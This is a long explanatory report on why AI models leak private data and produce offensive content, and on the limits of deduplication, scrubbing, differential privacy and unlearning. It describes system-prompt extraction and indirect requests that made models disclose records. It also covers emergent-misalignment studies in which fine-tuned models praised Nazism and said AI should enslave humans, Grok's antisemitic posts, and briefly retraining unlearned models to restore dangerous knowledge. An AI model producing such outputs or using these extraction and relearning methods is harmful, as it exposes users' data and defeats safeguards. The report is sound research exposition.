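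Reasoning does not always make the final message safer either. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of small open models talk to each other on behalf of invented users. The reasoning version of Qwen3 8B revealed 2.2% of the facts it should have kept private, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary version. The difference was small, and the reasoning version also shared more of what the task required. Conversation length mattered more, as models leaked up to three times as much over six turns as in one.

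### Why a system prompt is a poor place for secrets

A model can copy text from its system prompt as easily as from a customer's question, and people have extracted hidden text even from large developers' systems. For example, Mireshghallah and colleagues used a published technique for extracting system prompts to obtain the template in which OpenAI's software presented memories to the model in September 2025. They used this template to make their test realistic.

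Telling a model to keep the contents confidential protects them unevenly. Otroshi Shahreza mainly tested Apertus, an open Swiss model that comes in two sizes. When a user asked directly for another person's records, the smaller version disclosed them 26% of the time and the larger one 4%. When the user asked in a certain indirect way, the rates were 96% and 95%, and a stricter instruction lowered them only to 93% and 88%. Gemma 4 31B disclosed nothing when given the same requests.

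A refusal can also reveal private information. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one, but for only 25% of those who did not. It usually answered "no" for the others. Anyone who knew this pattern could infer from a refusal that the person was more likely to have a diagnosis.

The harm from disclosing a prompt depends on what it contains. It does no harm if customers learn that the pharmacy told its assistant to be polite, but someone could misuse a password, so OWASP advises against putting secrets in the prompt. If the assistant needs to check stock in a protected database, ordinary software can hold the password, log in and pass only the result to the model.

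### When a chat becomes training data

A conversation can also leak to a stranger long after it ends, if the developer trains a new model on it and the model memorises part of it. For example, if an engineer pastes an unreleased product plan into a chatbot, someone else could later obtain parts of the plan with a prompt that resembles its opening. Deleting the chat from the engineer's account after training would not remove the memorised text from the model's weights.

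Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so the danger is greater for text that many people paste, such as a company's standard contract, than for a chat that appears in the training data only once.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) tested whether training on conversations can expose what users wrote. They trained two diffusion models, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, on 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Given a reply from the training data, the models could sometimes reconstruct the prompt that produced it. The pairs came from a public collection, and the researchers repeated the training on them several times to make memorisation measurable. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training can expose users' prompts, but it does not show how often a commercial chatbot reveals one customer's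 messages to another.

A user who opts out of training closes this route, but the assistant can still put the same information in the wrong email.

### Leaks that do not come from the model's words

Many exposures of chatbot conversations are ordinary security failures, though news reports often call them AI leaks. One example is the exposure of storage belonging to the AI platform 302.ai in October 2026. Outsiders who can open a company's stored files can read them whether or not a model is running. Such an incident may do more harm than any of the leaks described above, but it is not evidence of how well a model controls its output, and better training would not have prevented it.

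Dana's assistant has permission to read her memories and to send email from her account, so it could tell her manager about the clinic without anyone breaking in. Encryption and strong passwords would not prevent this.

### Keeping the data out of the context

A model cannot leak data from its context if the data was never put there. *AskWearables* compared three ways of giving assistants a user's health data. When all the raw data was in the context, 55.0% of runs leaked. When the assistant could fetch data through open-access tools, 23.7% leaked. When separate software released only the minimum data that the user had approved for the task, 0.3% leaked, or one run in 300. Nearly all the improvement came from open models, since the three leading commercial models hardly leaked in any condition.

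The software worked because it did not depend on the model's judgement. During the 300 runs, it refused all 172 requests the models made for data the user had not approved. The only leak occurred when a small model told a manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours", although the approved data contained no sleep figures. A model can still guess information it has not received, just as a chatbot can invent a real person's phone number.

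Telling a model to ignore data it can still reach is a much weaker protection. *GapLeak* found that such instructions only partly reduced disclosure and made agents complete fewer tasks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a secret number in the context can subtly change a model's replies on other subjects, sometimes enough for a trained program to work out the number. Using a second model to remove private details in advance still relies on a model to judge what is private. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and found the results unsatisfactory.

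An assistant that has no information about Dana's treatment cannot help her prepare questions for her doctor, so the software has to release different data for different tasks. This is easy for a fixed task and hard for an open-ended request. Dana's email is an easy case because the assistant needs only her manager's name and the hours when she will be away. If the software releases nothing else, the assistant has no information about her clinic to reveal.

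## Why do models produce offensive or unsuitable content that nobody asked for?

A model can build an insult from ordinary words, so keeping private data out of the context cannot stop an assistant from insulting someone. Abusive training text, careless instructions, bad examples in later training and long conversations all make insulting replies more likely. Whether a reply is unsuitable depends partly on who reads it.

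### Continuing in the tone of the text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, on about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every opening. An automated tool called Perspective scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic. Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

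GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger, did so for 50% of the non-toxic openings.

More than a third of those "non-toxic" openings must have come from sentences that Perspective had rated toxic as a whole. The researchers had picked equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity and cut each sentence in half. About half of the whole sentences were toxic, but only 22% of the openings were. An opening such as "he is full of" is harmless by itself, but a model that predicts human writing well will give a high probability to an insult coming next.

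GPT-2 could also turn toxic with no opening at all. In 25 attempts, it had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text. If r is the chance for a single text, then

$$1-(1-r)^{25} = 0.33 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 1.6\%$$

Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a document is much longer than the 20 tokens GPT-2 generated each time.

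Changing the training text gives better evidence that it was responsible. Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages and another on toxic ones. They gave each copy 25 attempts at continuing each of the non-toxic openings. The first wrote something toxic at least once for 23% of the openings, and the second for 77%. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered the original model's rate only from 48% to 43%, since people can be abusive without using those words.

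Perspective makes mistakes. The researchers agreed with it on 80 of 100 GPT-2 texts, and such tools tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". The percentages also describe models without the post-training that today's chatbots receive. But current models still start from pre-training, which teaches them to continue a text in the same tone.

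### Three lines of instructions

An operator's instructions can change the tone of every reply at once. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler in July 2025.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives xAI's timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that Grok depended on, which unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. xAI noticed the offensive posts the next morning. It disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

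xAI then looked for the cause by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find out which ones matter. It blamed three lines, according to a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

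None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the second and third could appear in the instructions for a friendly shop assistant. Their effect depended on the conversation, because matching the tone of earlier posts produces banter in a thread about football but more hate speech in a thread already full of it. xAI found that the lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, and stick to the tone of earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused. GPT-2 had continued hostile text without any instructions, whereas Grok had been instructed to match the tone.

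Musk also wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so open to manipulation by users. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

The company's explanation may be incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, shortly before the faulty update, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably played a part. They must have contributed something, because an instruction can only raise the probability of text that the model's weights can produce.

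A bad line in a system prompt affects every conversation, so many failures occur at once. A developer who measured Grok's rate of antisemitic replies in the week before 8 July would have learned little about the rate on that day.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Operators can also change a model's weights by fine-tuning it, or training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on examples of one kind of bad behaviour can cause many other kinds. They call this emergent misalignment and first described it in February 2025.

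Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in response to new requests more than 80% of the time. But it also behaved badly when asked eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It praised Nazi ideology, asserted that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Another model excluded incoherent answers and classed 20% of the rest as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The share was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

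Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, since it is deceptive to give flawed code to a programmer who did not ask for flaws, but not to a teacher who did.

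Even fine-tuning on number sequences can have this effect. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results without including the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, mostly when the format of the questions resembled that of the training examples.

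The 20% figure does not apply to everyday conversation, because the researchers selected the eight questions. They also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### Why does the misbehaviour spread?

One explanation is that the bad examples bring out a character the model already learned in pre-training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, using a tool that splits this activity into about 2.1 million features, each a pattern that tends to accompany some kind of text. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the activity of ordinary GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. This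 is stronger evidence than a correlation between the feature and misalignment would be.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can make it misbehave generally. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the paper finds that general misbehaviour is a more stable solution and a more efficient one, since it takes less adjustment than misbehaving only on code.

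*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that the whole model switches to an evil character. The researchers measured how close 822 ordinary prompts were to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activity, then scored the fine-tuned models' replies for evilness. Replies tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and training data. The researchers used whichever layer of each model gave the best result and averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the link is probably weaker for individual prompts.

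The researchers also rewrote the training examples in a different form while keeping the content. They turned bad medical advice into computer code that contained the same advice, and insecure code into advice about programming. These changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also found a direction in a model's activity that seemed to cause misalignment after training on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model behave worse, but it should have helped if both models had adopted the same evil character.

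Both accounts may be partly right. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues studied smaller open models with a different method. A model could contain a toxic persona that appears mainly when prompts resemble its bad training examples. Betley and colleagues' results with number sequences fit this, since the effect was strongest when the questions looked like the training data.

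Researchers also disagree about how lasting the damage is. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to undo the effect of training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples also seemed to repair the models almost at once, but the paper traces most of that quick recovery to a difference in the length of the training replies. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly turn the models bad and then good again.

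An operator is unlikely to cause broad misalignment with a few bad examples. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang's team found that at least 75% of the programming examples had to be insecure to cause it. Most of the experiments used examples written by another model. When Wang's team used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

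### Long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. According to GeekWire, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose wrote that a conversation with it unsettled him so deeply that he could not sleep. Microsoft admitted in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone".

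Microsoft suggested two reasons: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A long conversation also gives a model more of its own text to continue, so one strange reply makes another more likely.

In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of five questions per session and 50 per day. It reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the limit affected few people. The limit prevented the problem by cutting conversations short, but it did not make the model behave better in long ones.

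More than two years later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a similar weakness in ChatGPT. It said the chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions the subject, but might give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced changes to help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge gradually.

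*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tries to measure this kind of drift inside a model. The axis is a direction in the model's internal activity that runs from its usual assistant character towards other characters. In each conversation, the researchers gave Qwen 3 32B, an open model, one of 275 roles, asked it a harmless question, and then made a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel that was about equally far from the assistant. These conversations had only two turns, so the experiment doesn't show how often a long conversation makes a model drift.

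*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used more natural conversations. The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older versions of ChatGPT, for messages that had drawn unsuitable social behaviour, including flattery, claims to have feelings, and failing to admit to being an AI. They then gave these messages to 26 newer models. These models behaved unsuitably more often in conversations of two to five turns than in replies to a single opening message. Length may not be the only reason, because the researchers chose longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. The later messages may therefore have been harder to answer well.

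### When the reader is a child

A romantic story may suit an adult who asked for it, but the same story would be wrong for a ten-year-old. Children seldom mention their age when they type a request.

Huang and colleagues discuss *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. In their account, he first used the chatbot for homework help, then began to confide in it, and eventually asked it for help in killing himself. Whether or not the chatbot contributed to his death, the case shows how the same person's use of a product can shift from suitable to dangerous. A warm reply that invites someone to keep confiding might comfort a lonely adult but deepen a vulnerable teenager's dependence.

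OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes tighter limits for younger users on sexual content, emotional reliance and advice related to eating disorders. OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone known or predicted to be under 18. If the system wrongly predicts that a child is an adult, its reply can follow the rules for adults and still be unsuitable.

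### How common is it now?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) has the best public figures on disallowed content in ordinary conversations. It is the full paper on the method OpenAI uses to forecast failures from past chats. To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model look for disallowed content in real ChatGPT replies after each release. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and cover only the reasoning versions of the models, which OpenAI calls "Thinking".

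| Disallowed content per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The paper compares nine categories of disallowed content across all four models. About one GPT-5.4 reply in 900 contains disallowed sexual content, and about one in 2,600 contains hate. The rates for all nine categories add up to 274 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. Some replies may fall into more than one category, so at most one reply in 365 contains disallowed content of these kinds. A typical user would rarely see such a reply, but a service that writes billions of replies a day would produce a great many.

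Changes in what people ask, or in the system prompt, could explain part of the rise in hate from 11.4 to 39.0, so the rise does not prove that the models got worse. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

These rates include offensive content that users asked for. A sexual story that someone requested counts the same as a sexual remark in a reply about gardening. The share of replies with unrequested offensive content must be lower than the rates in the table, but the difference can't be calculated from the table.

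The sample also excludes chats from people who do not let OpenAI train on them, "temporary" chats that users choose not to save, chats with attached files, and chats from business accounts. It leaves out products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so it would not include the pharmacy's assistant or a talking toy.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* does not give comparable rates. OpenAI ran its main tests of disallowed content without the product's filters and other safeguards, using difficult conversations in which earlier models had responded poorly. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The system card reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all its safety tests.

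GPT-5.4's results on difficult tests can differ greatly from its behavior in everyday use. On hard prompts, 21% of its replies broke the rules on harassment, over 300 times the rate in ordinary conversations. Tests can also miss problems, as GPT-5.4 made no errors on the hard prompts about extremism, but in real use 4.6 replies per 100,000 contained disallowed extremist content.

Milder kinds of unsuitable behaviour seem to be more common. Even Grok 4.7, which did best of the 26 models in *EUDAIMONIA*, broke at least one rule in its replies to 32.2% of the opening messages. GPT-6 Astra did so for 40.7%. Grok 3 had the worst score, so xAI's models went from last place to first in 19 months. Letting models reason for longer did not help.

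These percentages are also higher than an ordinary user would see. From 1.4 million English messages, the researchers kept only 322 that had drawn bad replies from ChatGPT. They then added 647 messages, rewritten to make violations more likely while still sounding natural. The test therefore measures how models handle awkward but innocent messages, not how often people send them.

### Provocation and poor decisions

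A sceptic could object that people caused most of the famous failures. Microsoft said Bing's change of tone "requires a lot of prompting", which most users would never do. xAI wrote the lines that triggered Grok's failure, and some users encouraged it. Betley and colleagues trained their models on thousands of bad examples. On this view, the cases show poor decisions rather than a limit that every language model shares.

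That is a fair reading of the individual cases, and the repairs support it. Microsoft could shorten the sessions, and xAI could find and remove the lines it blamed, without either company having to invent a new kind of model. We also can't tell from these episodes how often a carefully run product offends users who did nothing to provoke it.

But calling a decision poor implies that someone could have known better. After the posts appeared, xAI had to run experiments to find out which lines had caused them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad effects of narrow training. An operator who cannot foresee what an instruction or a set of examples will do has limited control, even if every mistake is easy to correct afterwards.

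A user's provocation is also a weaker excuse for a model's reply when the reply is public. Roose was the only person in his conversation with Bing, but anyone reading a thread on X could see what Grok wrote to somebody else.

Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and roughly 270 contained hate. OpenAI could test the sceptic's view on its own data by counting how many of those 270 replies answered a request for hateful text, to see how much of the problem comes from users who wanted it.

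## Can unwanted text be kept out of a model or removed from it?

Developers can remove unwanted text from the data before training, change the training procedure so that no single passage has much effect, or try to erase the text from the model's weights afterwards. These measures differ in how much they reduce exposure, and even more in what they guarantee.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text most readily, so removing duplicates from the training data is an obvious first step. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a small part of a large web collection is repeated many times, while most of the rest is hardly repeated at all.

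Lee and colleagues built two tools. One deletes documents that nearly match another document, and the other deletes repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 dataset and two more on the cleaned versions. Models trained on uncleaned text copied more than 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Those trained on cleaned text produced memorised text ten times less often, and they reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps.

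The models trained on cleaned text still tended to memorise passages that had been very common before the cleaning. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate. For example, a program that looks for exact matches would treat thousands of copies of a licence as different texts if each named a different company, even though a lawyer would consider them the same.

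The benefit can also be much smaller than tenfold. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two sets of open models called Pythia, one trained on an ordinary collection and the other on a deduplicated copy. The largest model trained on the ordinary collection had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, and deduplication lowered the rates only slightly. One possible reason is that the developers trained the second set on the smaller, deduplicated collection one and a half times, so half of the text was repeated.

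Al Sahili and colleagues found that models can also memorise text that occurs only once, which deduplication does not address. Removing duplicates therefore lowers the overall rate of copying but does not guarantee that a model won't reproduce a particular passage, such as the one web page with the plumber's phone number.

### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing means searching the training text for personal details and deleting or replacing them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July, advise developers to filter out details that have a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers. A program can find these with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "ten digits, possibly with spaces or hyphens between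 them". The EDPB also advises developers to skip some websites, such as those used mainly by children, and to replace real details with invented ones where feasible.

A filter that searches for patterns misses text that doesn't fit them, such as a phone number spelled out in words. It also cannot distinguish a private mobile number from a pharmacy's public one, which customers need. Even a very good filter leaves a lot behind at this scale. If a collection contained 100 million phone numbers and the filter caught 99% of them, a million would remain.

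Many private facts have no fixed format, and some do not appear in full on any page. Suppose a village newsletter names Tom Reed as the new head of the local primary school, and an anonymous parent from the same village mentions on a health forum that the new head has started dialysis. Neither page reveals a named person's illness, so a program or person checking one page at a time would pass both. A model trained on both pages could connect them and answer a question about Tom Reed's health.

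The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft from July, account for this problem. Data passes the EDPB's main test for anonymity if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about that person. The forum post contains no name, but it fails the test because it can be linked to other data. To catch it, a scrubbing program would have to compare every page with every other page that might help identify the person, including pages published later.

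### Leaving out a whole subject

Developers can also remove everything on a dangerous or offensive subject from the pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out documents about biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats, as anyone with a copy of the weights could. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pre-training. The filtering did not make them worse on unrelated subjects.

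Filtering kept dangerous information out of the models' weights, but the models could still understand and use it when it appeared in their context, for example in search results.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company left material about cyberattacks out of training because it planned to publish the weights, and a model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. Moonshot also trained a version that included this material and compared the two on tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws.

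| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot removed material that teaches hacking, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The version without these cuts had improved on its predecessor by 57 percentage points, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

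A likely reason is that breaking into a program takes much the same skill as repairing one. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and a model that good at programming can work out many attacks for itself. Another possible reason is that Moonshot made the cuts after pre-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training was still in the weights. Kimi is therefore a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers trained their models from scratch.

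How well filtering the training data works also depends on the subject. Making a biological weapon depends partly on specialised facts that few documents contain, so a developer can remove most of those documents. Hacking is harder to prevent this way because it depends more on general skill, and insults are harder still. GPT-2 wrote some toxic text even after Gehman and colleagues trained it further on non-toxic web pages.

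### Limiting the effect of any one passage

Differential privacy lets a model train on sensitive text but limits how much any one piece of that text can affect the trained model.

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Take two collections of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one piece of text in D is blank in D′. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

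$$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε, epsilon, limits how many times more likely a result can become because of one piece of text. The number δ, delta, is a small allowance on top. Smaller values mean more privacy. If both were zero, no piece of text could have any effect, and the model would learn nothing.

The "result" can be the finished model or anything produced from it, such as its reply to a question. The limit therefore holds even against extraction methods that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that testing cannot provide.

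Developers usually achieve this by changing how the weights adjust during training. At each step, ordinary training works out which adjustment would most improve the model's predictions for each piece of text in a batch, then averages these adjustments. The private version adds two operations:

1. Clipping. If the adjustment g<sub>i</sub> for a piece of text is larger than a limit C, the software shrinks it to size C. An unusual passage, such as a list of phone numbers, can then pull on the weights no harder than any other.
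2. Noise. The software adds random numbers to the total before it averages.

For a batch of B pieces of text, the adjustment is

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

where z is random noise drawn from a bell curve and σ sets its strength. Because the noise is on a similar scale to the most that one passage can contribute, it hides whether that passage was present. A pattern that thousands of passages share, such as a rule of grammar, adds up across the batch and stands out from the noise.

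### What VaultGemma guarantees

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The team trained it on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as an earlier model, Gemma 2, in 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each (*VaultGemma*, 2025). The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words.

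Suppose the plumber's ten-digit number appears in just one of those sequences. A model trained without that sequence could only guess, with a chance of 10<sup>−10</sup> of getting the number right. For VaultGemma, the chance is at most

$$e^{2} \times 10^{-10} + 1.1 \times 10^{-10} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about one in 1.2 billion, whatever question someone asks.

The team also ran the standard extraction test on about a million passages from the training data, counting both exact matches and near-copies that differed by up to 10%. They found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but some in every other Gemma model they tested. By the rule of three, finding none in a million passages puts the true rate below about three in a million, provided the passages were typical. Newer Gemma models memorise less than older ones because Google has improved their design and training, but VaultGemma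 used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so those improvements cannot explain the result.

### Why repeated text escapes the guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences, not to people or facts. The team points out that it treats two copies of the same training sequence separately. If the plumber's number appears in several sequences, blanking out one copy changes little, so the guarantee allows the model to learn the number from the others.

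The protection weakens quickly with repetition. If a fact appears in k sequences, the definition has to be applied k times, blanking out one sequence at a time. When a model that never trained on the fact has a chance P<sub>0</sub> of producing it, the limit becomes

$$P \leq e^{k\varepsilon}P_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

With seven copies, the upper limit for the plumber's number rises from one in 1.2 billion to about one in 7,000. With twelve, it exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. The real chance may be far lower than these limits. But seven copies is realistic, because the team's data mix could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three.

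This gap is hard to close because a private model relies on it to learn anything. VaultGemma can learn that Paris is the capital of France because the fact appears in a huge number of sequences. The procedure cannot distinguish that fact from a private address that hundreds of people have reposted to harass someone. Developers could treat everything about one person as a single unit, but they would first have to find it all, which is the same problem that makes scrubbing fail.

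Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model, for example on a hospital's records. The VaultGemma team warns that this protects the fine-tuning data but not the pre-training text, which the model may already have memorised.

### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. Its performance is closer to that of the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

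| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The largest gap is in trivia. This fits Feldman's argument that a model must memorise rare facts to be accurate about them. Limiting the effect of each passage on the model restricts its learning of useful rare facts as much as private ones. This limit may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 1B also had a newer design and training recipe.

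*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' writing was factually correct. On artificial intelligence topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and Gemma 3 1B averaged 51.9%. On science topics, they averaged 39.5% and 50.4% respectively. VaultGemma scored higher than GPT-2, but only slightly on science. Lower accuracy can also affect privacy, since a model that has not stored the plumber's number may invent one that belongs to somebody else.

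VaultGemma is far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots, so these figures do not show how much performance a leading model would lose with differential privacy. But they help explain why a company that competes on accuracy would hesitate to use it.

### Trying to make a model forget

The surest way to remove text a model has learned is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Retraining a large model for each complaint is far too expensive. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the finished model.

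The simplest method reverses training by changing the weights to raise the penalty on the unwanted text rather than lower it. Further training on ordinary text limits the damage to the rest of what the model learned. Another method, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject and is designed to leave that activity unchanged for other text. After either treatment, a model may fail questions it used to answer correctly.

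A model that fails a question can still contain the knowledge needed to answer it, though. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues took models that had undergone the unlearning method RMU and trained them briefly on ten unrelated examples. The models recovered most of the dangerous knowledge. Since the examples contained none of it, it must have remained in the weights.

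Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They retrained models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other forgotten facts that the first set would not help them guess. The retraining restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. If unlearning had erased the facts, relearning one set should not have brought back the other.

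The knowledge can even return by accident. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it needs less memory. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but 83% after rounding to four bits per weight. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase the changes.

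*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more robust form of unlearning. The researchers first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then added heavy random noise to a copy of the model's weights and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that the first step hid but did not remove rarely affects those outputs, so the copy has little chance to learn it. In small-scale tests, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. This is good evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge more thoroughly than older methods did. But the method still needs more than half the computation of retraining, so it is of little use for deleting one person's phone number.

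### When someone asks to be erased

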